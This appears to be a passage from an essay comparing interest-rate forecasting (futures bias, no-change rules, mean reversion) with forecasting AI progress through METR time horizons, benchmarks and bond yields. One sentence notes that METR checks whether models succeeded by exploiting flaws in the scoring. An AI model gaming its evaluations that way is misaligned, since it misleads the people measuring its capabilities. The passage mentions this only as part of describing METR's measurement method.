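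For forecasts up to a year ahead, mistakes are probably a better explanation than a varying premium. But the method assumes that the survey panel and the traders who set prices believed the same thing. If some traders knew in late 2000 that rates would fall further than the panel thought, part of what the method counts as a mistake was a premium. The case for a varying premium is stronger for longer bonds. In *Expected returns in Treasury Bonds*, Cieslak and Povala (2015) used yields to estimate a measure of this premium, which predicted bond returns even in data they had not used to estimate it.

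A forecaster can correct the bias without knowing its cause, as long as the pattern lasts. Fed staff used to subtract 0.01 percentage points for each month ahead. That is too little on average, according to the table above, and far too little in a recession.

### Why expected AI might raise interest rates

If bond prices contain forecasts of the policy rate, they may also contain forecasts of whatever drives interest rates over decades, including AI. This idea began as a forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish and became a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). The argument goes like this:

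1. Transformative AI would either push world economic growth above 30 percent a year or, if it escaped human control, cause human extinction.
2. People who expect to be far richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save.
3. If people save less, borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates.
4. Long-term real interest rates are low, so either investors don't expect transformative AI for decades or the market is badly wrong.

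The second and third steps come from a textbook formula, the Ramsey rule. In simplified form,

r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 percent, γ of 1 and growth of 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. With growth of 30 percent it is 31 percent.

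Actual rates are nothing like that. Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent at the end of March in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. Nominal yields have risen since, but not enough to change the conclusion.

However, the test is poor at detecting moderate probabilities. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that AI will make money worthless within 30 years, through either extinction or abundance. By the paper's logic, a bond that pays out in 30 years should lose 20 percent of its price. Spread over 30 years, that adds only about 0.75 points to its yield, and a 50 percent chance adds 2.3 points. A real rate of 2.75 percent rules out near-certainty but could easily include a 20 percent chance. Shorter bonds provide a better test, because a 20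 percent chance within ten years would add about 2.2 points to a ten-year yield.

The link between growth and interest rates is also less certain than the formula suggests. Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They found a similar result using survey-based real rates from 89 countries. Earlier studies, which mostly used short-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a modest or negative relationship. The new data are better suited to the question, but the bond comparisons use overlapping periods from four similar countries, none of which grew at close to 30 percent.

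Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new kinds of goods instead of more of the old ones, people may still value extra money highly when they are rich, which would give them a reason to save.

The effect of AI on interest rates also depends on who gets the money. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets, and the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. It assumed that the wealthy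 would control more AI labour, so people compete for wealth in advance and drive rates up. Fed officials also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Governor Michael Barr, who expects AI to raise the long-run rate, and contrast this with Kevin Warsh's view that AI will hold down inflation and allow lower rates.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields move when news about AI arrives, rather than what level of interest rates AI implies. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

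Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. Inflation-linked yields fell too. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the models' release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to them.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) around the release date. Yields fell clearly around releases in the first group but did not change significantly around those in the second.

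To test whether chance could explain the overall decline, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random release dates from the same calendar years. With 15 trading days on either side of each release, and after correcting for the many maturities tested, the probability of a result this extreme was about 4 percent. With 30 days on either side it was 13 percent, which isn't significant by the usual standard. Over half the releases were in 2025, so the windows overlap and one stretch of falling yields can count several times. The result mostly holds when any single release is removed, including those of 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but it is no longer significant without certain pairs or trios.

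According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, whose weights companies keep private, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Christensen and Rudebusch ran a narrower test, adding up the changes in their long-run real rate estimates over three-day windows around AI releases. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in those windows, although they rose by about a point over the whole period. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI news is driving long-run rates up. But the test isn't independent evidence, because they took their release dates from Andrews and Farboodi and from Björkegren. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise and Fed meetings for none of it, so they call the rise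 a puzzle.

Share prices are even less informative. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, moved in a clear pattern around the releases. Chow and colleagues had warned that share prices would be hard to interpret, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, while a higher risk of extinction lowers share prices. Investment may be a better sign of what companies believe. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter (2026) in which large technology firms' spending on AI, together with industry forecasts, implies expectations of high but very uncertain growth.

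### What the falling yields could mean

By Chow and colleagues' logic, a fall in yields means that investors expect less growth or see less risk of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that chance add up to 2.9 points.

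That is hard to believe. The yearly chance could fall by 2.9 points only if it was at least 2.9 percent beforehand or rose between releases. A yearly chance of 2.9 percent amounts to nearly 60 percent over 30 years, and bond investors probably didn't think the chance was that high in November 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

One theory is that AI makes the US government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) starts from CBO estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly over a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but spend only $43 billion less on mandatory programmes. Faster growth should therefore improve its finances, and the paper estimates that an extra 0.1 points a year would lower Treasury yields by about 0.7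 points if investors priced it in fully. The theory assumes that Congress wouldn't spend the extra revenue on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. It also implies that insurance against a US default should get cheaper around AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong sign of that.

Another possibility is that AI news makes wealthy people richer. They save more of their money than others do and put some of those savings into safe bonds. In that case yields could fall even though investors expect faster growth, as in Maresca's second model.

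None of these theories explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases weren't bad news. On a second Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose by 0.5 points on average even around the 13 releases that pushed the first forecast later.

The study is decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI releases, but poor evidence about what they expect AI to do, because economists don't yet agree whether good news about AI should raise or lower the yield. Economists do agree that a higher futures rate means a higher expected policy rate or a higher premium.

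### Bets that may never pay

Market prices have another weakness as forecasts of transformative AI, because investors who bet on it correctly may not benefit from their winnings. Andrews and Farboodi point out that a payment after human extinction is worth nothing to investors today, and a payment in a world of unlimited abundance may be worth nothing either.

This distorts prediction markets in particular. Suppose a contract pays $1 if transformative AI arrives by 2035, and traders agree that the chance is 30 percent. They also think a dollar will be worth only a tenth as much to them in that world as in the ordinary one. Leaving interest aside, the fair price is

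(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.04

Someone who reads the price as a probability would conclude that traders see a 4 percent chance. If the event were extinction, the price would be zero whatever the chance. A term premium is the same kind of distortion, but in the futures market it was a few tenths of a point at most in ordinary times, and economists could estimate it from hundreds of months of outcomes. Transformative AI has no past outcomes from which to estimate the distortion.

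The same problem weakens the incentive to correct a wrong bond price. A trader who expects transformative AI in ten years could bet that long-term yields will rise. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds while money still matters, and the trader may have to cover years of losses first.

Metaculus users don't bet money, so the chance that AI makes money worthless doesn't affect their answers, but they also don't lose anything by being wrong. Since autumn 2023 they have consistently put the probability of human-level AI before 2040 above 95 percent. If bond investors agreed, and also thought that human-level AI would make money worthless, yields on bonds due in 2040 would be about 20 percentage points higher than they are. The yields alone can't show whether they are lower because human-level AI wouldn't bring 30 percent growth, because investors disagree with Metaculus,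 or because prices don't reflect such beliefs.

Halperin replies that markets are forward-looking and good at predicting the future. People in San Francisco have put tens of billions of dollars behind the belief that AI will soon transform the economy, but investors in the much larger bond market don't seem to hold it with any confidence. This is a reasonable point about average opinion. A trader could profit before the transformation happens, since yields would start rising as soon as enough investors became convinced. This incentive is the main advantage of prices over surveys, whose respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly.

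But the evidence that money-backed forecasts are accurate comes mostly from contracts that settle within a year and pay in dollars worth about the same whichever side wins. Some forecasts of AI meet those conditions. A market on AI companies' revenue or the best score on a benchmark at the end of next year would settle on time, and the winners could still use the money. After enough contracts had settled, economists could measure the bias in the prices, as Piazzesi and Swanson did with 17 years of futures data.

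## Simple rules: no change and trend extrapolation

A skill score compares a forecaster with a naive rule. The rule should leave no room for judgement, because otherwise the scorer could adjust it after the event to make the forecaster look good or bad. The no-change forecast meets this standard, but trend extrapolation, the more natural rule for AI, doesn't quite, because someone has to choose which past period to extrapolate from.

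### Treasury yields and the no-change forecast

There is a good reason to expect the no-change forecast to do well on yields. Investors who were sure that the 10-year yield would fall next month would buy now, before the price rose, and their buying would push the yield down today. Today's yield therefore already reflects most of what investors can foresee about next month, and what is left is news. Statisticians call a series with unpredictable changes like these a random walk. If its monthly changes have a typical size s, the typical miss of a no-change forecast h months ahead is

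s × √h

and nobody can do better without knowing the news in advance. With monthly changes of 0.25 points, an invented figure, the typical miss is 0.43 points after three months and 0.87 after a year.

Yields can't behave exactly like this, or they would eventually drift to 50 percent, and economists have long tried to use the difference to make better forecasts. Duffee's handbook chapter *Forecasting Interest Rates* (2013) surveys the models they built and critically examines the claim that anything besides current yields helps to forecast future ones.

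*Forecasting the Term Structure of Government Bond Yields* (Diebold and Li, 2003) introduced one of the most widely used models. The model reduces the yield curve (the yields on government debt of every maturity at one moment) to its level, slope and curvature. It then forecasts each from its own past and rebuilds the curve. It did well on data from 1985 to 2000, and many policy institutions adopted the approach.

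Altavilla, Giacomini and Ragusa (2014), in *Anchoring the Yield Curve Using Survey Expectations*, tested the model on the years that followed. They fitted it to data from 1985 to 1999, then forecast yields 3 to 12 months ahead through the end of 2012, refitting the model as new data arrived. The no-change forecast was substantially more accurate at nearly all maturities and horizons, and the model matched it only for the 10-year yield three months ahead. The model still fitted past yields well, but adding economic data or Blue Chip survey forecasts didn't make its predictions more accurate.

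The surveys clearly beat the model only for the 3-month yield. For maturities from six months to ten years, the model's forecasts contained information that the Blue Chip consensus lacked. Altavilla and colleagues suggest that the surveys did better at three months because that yield follows the policy rate most closely, and economists can take the Fed's announcements into account, while a model fitted to past yields can't. In August 2011, for example, the Fed said it expected to keep its rate exceptionally low at least until mid-2013.

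They then made the model's forecast of the 3-month yield match the survey's and adjusted its other forecasts to fit. This improved accuracy by about 30 percent on average, and it was the only method they tried that beat the no-change forecast between 2000 and 2012. So forecasters can beat the rule, but here it took both a model and a survey, and much of the gain seems to have come from listening to the Fed.

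Models did better in other studies. *Forecasting Interest Rates and Inflation* (Chun, 2006) compared 21 regular Blue Chip forecasters with a range of models between 1993 and 2006. Futures prices were best for the federal funds rate one and two months ahead, and some individual forecasters did very well on short and medium maturities at short forecast horizons. At longer horizons, the best models were those that Chun had adjusted to pull their forecasts toward a long-run average. Models also consistently beat the survey forecasters on 5-year and 10-year yields. Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, reported that a model that separates expected policy rates from the term premium beat a "random walk" at long forecast horizons. But the blog's random walk forecast was the average yield over the past year, which lags when yields are trending, so it was easier to beat than today's yield.

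The disagreement is mostly about which years to test. Models that look good in one period often fail in the next, as do proposed predictors of bond returns. Econbrowser's *Forecasting interest rates* (2015) describes a study that re-estimated earlier researchers' models on data from after their publication. None of the proposed predictors held up very well except the level and slope of the yield curve.

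That exception is compatible with a good no-change forecast. Suppose again that a one-year Treasury yields 4 percent and a two-year Treasury 4.5 percent, which implies a one-year yield of 5 percent a year from now. If the one-year yield stays at 4 percent instead, the two-year Treasury will return about 5 percent over the first year, compared with 4 percent for the one-year Treasury. So when the curve slopes upward and yields don't move, long bonds earn more than short ones, and the slope predicts the extra return.

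### Why no change is too easy a rival for AI

The argument for forecasting no change depends on the direction of changes being unpredictable. If a series grows by an average of g a year, a no-change forecast will be too low by about g × h after h years, even if there is little noise. For yields, the average yearly change is small compared with the noise. Yields fell by an average of well under half a percentage point a year during the long decline that began in the early 1980s, while the 10-year yield moved across a range of 1.3 points in the year to November 2026.

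For the task time horizon, growth is much larger than the noise, so anyone who merely guessed that AI would improve would beat a no-change forecast. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a no-change forecast is 1.7 doublings too low after one year and 8.6 too low after five, when the actual horizon is about 380 times the forecast.

Trend extrapolation already assumes that improvement will continue at its past pace, so a forecaster can beat it only by knowing something about how the pace will change. This is hard. In the 2022 tournament, even the median of everyone's forecasts didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

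### METR's trend after 20 months

The best-known trend to extrapolate comes from METR. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that AI Futures Project called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

To place a model on its chart, METR runs it six times on each task and checks whether it succeeded by exploiting flaws in the scoring. METR then fits a curve through the horizons of the best models by release date:

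horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m/d)

Here d is the doubling time in months. METR found that this exponential curve fitted the data on models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because the data showed no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

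When Kwa and colleagues (2025) published the trend for METR in March 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about one hour, and the doubling time was about seven months. (Later versions of their paper give a horizon of 110 minutes because they include newer models.) At that pace, the horizon doubles 2.9 times in the 20 months to November 2026, so extrapolating the trend gives a horizon of about 7.2 hours for that month.

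That month Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend's forecast was too low by a factor of 3.7, or 1.9 doublings, which is about 13 months of progress at the old pace. A no-change forecast of one hour would have been 4.8 doublings too low. Measured in doublings, trend extrapolation's error was about 60 percent smaller, but it still badly underestimated the pace.

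The new tasks make this comparison rough. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from March 2025 to reach 27 hours in November 2026, it would have started at about 35 minutes, but METR measured an hour at the time. Either progress sped up during those 20 months, the new tasks give lower horizons than the old ones, or both.

Errors in the human times could matter too. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, or about half a doubling. Such an error would mostly cancel out if it affected the 2025 and 2026 figures equally, but not if METR had given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because the longest tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

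### Which trend to extend

A year later, a forecaster extending METR's trend could choose among several doubling times. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole record since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The longest horizon measured was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

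The table extends each trend to November 2026 and compares the result with the 27 hours METR reported. Errors are in doublings, and a negative error means the forecast was too low.

| Starting point | Rule | Forecast for November 2026 | Error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, 1 hour | No change | 1 hour | −4.8 |
| March 2025, 1 hour | Doubling every 7 months | 7.2 hours | −1.9 |
| November 2025, 5.3 hours | No change | 5.3 hours | −2.3 |
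| November 2025, 5.3 hours | Doubling every 196 days | 19 hours | −0.5 |
| November 2025, 5.3 hours | Doubling every 131 days | 37 hours | +0.5 |
| November 2025, 5.3 hours | Doubling every 89 days | 93 hours | +1.8 |

The slowest trend was too low. The fastest was too high, by nearly as much as the March 2025 trend had undershot. A trend fitted to recent models responds quickly when the pace changes, but it uses fewer data points, so noise is more likely to look like a change of pace. Nobody could have known in January which period to use, so "extrapolate the trend" isn't a single forecast. A scorer who wants a rule without judgement has to fix the period before seeing the outcome.

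The measuring scale also affects the slope. Fithian estimated how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's measurements, the best models passed through this range as their time horizon grew from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet two years later. Part of the fast growth in those years therefore probably came from the scale rather than from better models. The scale can't explain the growth since then, because the horizons have all been above 30 minutes.

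Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to know when to abandon a trend. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added an allowance for faster recent progress. After METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) raised the guess to over 100. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast and far below the revised one.

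This doesn't settle the matter, since Cotra was forecasting performance on the kind of tasks METR used then. Cotra also had other evidence, such as AI agents writing a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Still, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, so it was a weak reason to raise a forecast fourfold.

A different benchmark gives a similar doubling time but very different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a set of unusual machine learning problems and finds that the horizon doubles about every 4.8 months. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate, and GPT-4 at 24 minutes, about six times METR's. The doubling time is therefore more dependable than a statement such as "AI can do 12-hour tasks", which depends heavily on which tasks the tester picked.

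### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Trend extrapolation can't be used for an ability that AI doesn't have, because there is no trend to extend. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argued that extrapolating from current abilities is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some level, but that it makes progress on other tasks look much too slow.

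Erdil's evidence is a series of past mistakes. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne reasoned that computers could only do what programmers could write explicit rules for, and deep learning disproved this within a decade. In the 2010s, when most AI systems learned to predict labels for data, a popular book described AI as a technology for cheap prediction. Language models then learned to write and program. A 2016 *Harvard Business Review* table of what AI could do included none of the abilities that seemed important by 2025, such as answering questions, programming and mathematics.

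Economic forecasts can contain the same mistake. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. As Erdil reconstructs it, the estimate assumes that language models can help with about 20 percent of tasks (weighted by wages), that 23 percent of those are worth the cost of automating, and that automating them cuts costs by about 15 percent. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models. But the 20 percent counts only tasks that AI could help with at the time, so any ability AI gained later would add to the total.

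The record in mathematics supports Erdil. AI had never solved a famous open problem, so there was no trend to extrapolate. The typical AI researcher surveyed in late 2024 expected the first solution to take about 30 years, but it took less than two. However, Erdil's argument doesn't show which missing abilities AI will gain, or when, and all of Erdil's examples are cases where extrapolation failed.

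Erdil instead estimates how hard a task is in principle, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. AI companies can already match the brain's estimated computing power, and on most tasks they have at least as much training data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with at most about 10^45 computing operations, and AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 by 2025. If the total needed is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude from 10^30 to 10^45, and developers use a thousand times more by 2030, they would cover 3 of those 15 orders and have a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm. Erdil halves this to allow for mistakes in the model, then argues that the true chance is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

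The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely. It has no track record, and nobody can score it before 2030. For trend extrapolation, we at least know how large past errors were, but only on tasks that someone has measured.

### Scores that saturate or that companies train for

Other critics worry that extending benchmark scores makes AI progress look faster than it is. One reason is that many scores have a ceiling. Suppose the top score on a test rises from 20 percent one year to 50 percent the next. A straight line predicts 80 percent in the third year and 110 percent in the fourth, which is impossible. The usual fix is to extrapolate the odds, meaning the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The odds quadruple from 0.25 to 1, so the same growth gives 4 and then 16, or scores of 80 and 94 percent. The two methods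 agree for the third year and diverge after that, so an accurate forecast one year ahead is little help in choosing between them for longer forecasts.

The task time horizon has no such ceiling in principle, but METR can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks. Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, which leaves few tasks to distinguish it from a better model. METR also had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

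Cotra raises the deeper problem that very long tasks may not be a distinct kind of task. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a project that takes one person a year usually consists of shorter pieces. If AI agents could divide up such projects well, a model able to do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, and a forecast of when models will reach 1,000 hours would mean little. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on.

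Companies also train their models for the abilities that benchmarks measure. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have tried to improve in those areas, and models are easy to train by trial and error there because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check.

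METR's November tests give some support to this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's overall capabilities index.

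The sharpest criticism comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares benchmark-based horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The comparison is indirect because Naam estimated METR horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index. Some of the real tasks may also be impossible for anyone.

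A gap between benchmarks and real work doesn't by itself invalidate a trend. If real horizons were always one thirty-third of the benchmark figure, both would double at the same pace, with the real one about five doublings behind. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolated between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish that, but the growth rate is the right thing to measure.

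### An audit of the measurements

Rate forecasters don't have to argue about any of this, because everyone uses the same published rates. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public data would not allow it without strong extra assumptions. The paper's audit of that data covers 62 AI systems and runs to 12 August 2026.

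The first obstacle was missing data. Forecasters often relate capability to training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, because companies' spending plans give some idea of how it will grow. But only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all of those released in 2026, and Costa's data had no horizons for the 35 open-weight systems. METR did measure some open-weight models in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, so the real gap in horizons is probably smaller. Companies decide what to disclose, so the compute estimates aren't missing at random and the seven systems may be unusual.

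Changes to the benchmarks also made the trend harder to extrapolate. Costa compared the horizons of seven systems under METR's original tasks and under Time Horizon 1.1, and found that each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95 percent confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that ratio, a seven-month doubling time becomes 5.8 months with no change in the models. The March 2025 trend would then have predicted about 11 hours for November 2026 instead of 7, and missed by 1.3 doublings instead of 1.9. The ratio doesn't cover METR's further change of tasks in November.

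How gains on one test convert to gains on another can depend on the units. Costa compared six systems on the MMLU exam and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Measured in odds, a given improvement on MMLU matched about the same improvement on MMLU-Pro, but measured in percentages, the improvement on MMLU-Pro was about 30 percent larger.

Finally, 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit came from METR's time horizon programme, so the evidence was about as concentrated as if it had come from two sources. METR's results share tasks and methods, so any flaw in these affects all 52. The agreement among points on METR's chart is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although the similar doubling time on WeirdML adds a little support. Costa doesn't blame METR, whose detailed records made the audit possible.

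Interest rate records aren't perfectly continuous either. For example, the long-term rate in CBO's comparison switches from a corporate bond rate to the 10-year Treasury yield. But both rates exist for the same dates, so anyone can measure the difference. For AI, Costa estimates that about 31 systems would have to be measured on two versions of METR's test to detect a 10 percent distortion between them. In January 2026 METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some older ones were no longer publicly available.

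## Why forecasts lean toward an average

Most professional forecasters of interest rates expect the current movement to continue for a few months and then fade, with rates drifting back toward a level the forecasters consider normal. Economists call this return to a normal level mean reversion. The Blue Chip panel's flat forecast of 3.0 percent for every year from 2020 to 2024 is a simple example. Forecasts like these miss in a recognisable pattern, and economists disagree about whether the pattern reflects a mistake by the forecasters.

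### Too low on the way up, too high on the way down

Central banks usually change their rates in a series of small steps in one direction, pause, and then take a similar series in the other. This pattern ought to be easy to predict. Goodhart and Lim (2011), in *Interest Rate Forecasts*, tested whether it is, using two sets of forecasts of three-month interest rates. One was the path that New Zealand's central bank published each quarter from 2000 to 2006. The other was the path implied by the market for short-dated British government debt from 1992 to 2004.

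They first checked whether the forecasts showed when rates would move. For each quarter of the path, they estimated

actual change in that quarter = a + b × forecast change in that quarter

If forecast changes come true on average, b is one. If they contain no information, b is zero.

| Quarter ahead | b, New Zealand | Variation explained | b, Britain | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
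| 1 | 1.30 | 43% | 0.94 | 51% |
| 2 | −0.04 | 0% | 0.87 | 25% |
| 3 | −0.68 | 3% | 0.65 | 15% |
| 4 | −1.29 | 7% | 0.43 | 5% |

New Zealand's central bank forecast the next quarter well, but its forecasts of later changes were worthless. British investors forecast reasonably well for two quarters and poorly after that. Goodhart and Lim concluded that forecasts are good for one quarter, fair for the second and useless from then on. They suggested that central banks publish forecasts for about the next six months and assume no change after that.

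They then sorted the errors by whether rates were rising or falling on the date being forecast. The table shows the average error in percentage points, where a negative number means the forecast was too low. The British forecasts were also too high on average, by an amount that grew with the forecast horizon, and Goodhart and Lim subtracted that average before sorting the errors.

| Quarters ahead | New Zealand, rising | New Zealand, falling | Britain, rising | Britain, falling |
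|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | +0.34 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| 2 | −0.14 | +0.69 | −0.26 | +0.19 |
| 3 | −0.23 | +0.88 | −0.45 | +0.38 |
| 4 | −0.23 | +0.99 | −0.41 | +0.39 |

Forecasts were too low while rates rose and too high while they fell. The errors for New Zealand's rising phases are not statistically significant in this table, but they become significant from the second quarter on if the test leaves out forecasts made before the latest change of direction. The average errors a year ahead then grow to −0.56 points in rising phases and +1.53 points in falling phases.

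These errors mostly cancel over the whole sample. The 24 New Zealand forecasts made a year ahead were too high by only about 0.18 points on average. A test for bias across all the years at once can miss the errors, which may be one reason studies of short-term forecasts often found little bias. Goodhart and Lim report that other researchers saw much the same pattern in the United States and Sweden. They also think this pattern explains why errors in futures prices follow the business cycle, which other economists attribute to a changing term premium.

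### Momentum and a pull toward the average

To explain the pattern, Goodhart and Lim proposed that forecasters combine two things: momentum, because a rate that has just risen tends to rise again, and a pull back toward the average. They estimated how strong each force actually was from past rates:

next change = B1 × last change + B2 × (current rate − average rate)

For New Zealand, B1 (the momentum) was 0.49 and B2 (the pull toward the average) was −0.13. Suppose the rate rose by 0.25 points last quarter. If it is now at its average, the formula predicts a further rise of about 0.12 points. If it is one point above average, the pull roughly cancels the momentum and the formula predicts almost no change. For Britain the momentum was stronger, at 0.66, and the pull weaker, at −0.09.

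The formula's predictions loosely resembled the real forecasts. In New Zealand, they explained 30 to 48 percent of the variation in the changes that the central bank forecast. In Britain, they explained 65 percent one quarter ahead but only 8 percent two years ahead.

Goodhart and Lim also found that forecasters gave less weight to mean reversion than the formula did. Rates returned to their average faster than forecasters expected during those years, so the forecasters were not relying too much on mean reversion. The comparison is a little unfair to them, though, because the formula uses the average of the whole period, which nobody could have known in advance.

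### How a fair forecast can miss in the same direction

Goodhart and Lim argue that forecasters allow for a small chance each quarter that rates will change direction, and that nobody can predict when this will happen. This produces one-sided errors even if the forecasters make no mistake, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose rates are rising by 0.25 points a quarter. Each quarter there is a 10 percent chance that they turn, and after a turn they fall by 0.25 points a quarter for the rest of the year. There are five possible outcomes after four quarters.

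| When rates turn | Probability | Change over the year | Error of a forecast of +0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 10.0% | −1.00 | +1.55 |
| Second quarter | 9.0% | −0.50 | +1.05 |
| Third quarter | 8.1% | 0.00 | +0.55 |
| Fourth quarter | 7.3% | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| No turn | 65.6% | +1.00 | −0.45 |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding the results gives an average rise of 0.55 points. That is the unbiased forecast, and it also has the lowest RMSE, at 0.70. Always forecasting the most likely outcome, a rise of 1.00, has an RMSE of 0.84. But the unbiased forecast is too low about two times in three, by 0.45 points, and when it is too high, which happens less often, it misses by more. If rates happen to rise for three years, an unbiased forecaster will be too low for nearly all of that time.

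The 10 percent is invented, but it is fairly close to the historical frequency. By Goodhart and Lim's dating, rates changed direction seven times in 48 quarters in Britain and four times in 28 quarters in New Zealand, or in roughly 15 percent of quarters. At 15 percent, the fair forecast would be a rise of only 0.35 points.

Sorting errors by phase therefore uses information that the forecasters didn't have. *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* (Hajdini and Kurmann, 2024) proves a more general version of this point. If the economy switches between regimes, even forecasters who know everything about how it works will make errors that depend on the regime and look predictable afterwards. Predictable errors alone don't show that forecasters are irrational.

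This argument doesn't excuse all of the New Zealand errors. At the end of 2000, the central bank expected the 90-day rate to rise from 6.67 to 7.26 percent over the next year, but it fell to 4.97 percent. Goodhart and Lim date the start of the fall to that same quarter. The example assumes that everyone notices a turn as soon as it happens, but the central bank was still forecasting a rise. Some of the fall was impossible to foresee, though, since the bank cut its rate after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

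### Forecasters who have to learn how the world works

Errors in forecasts of the US 3-month Treasury bill rate didn't cancel out, although by the same arithmetic they should once the sample contains enough turns in both directions. Between 1981 and 2019, year-ahead forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were too high by an average of 0.70 percentage points, even though the rate rose and fell several times.

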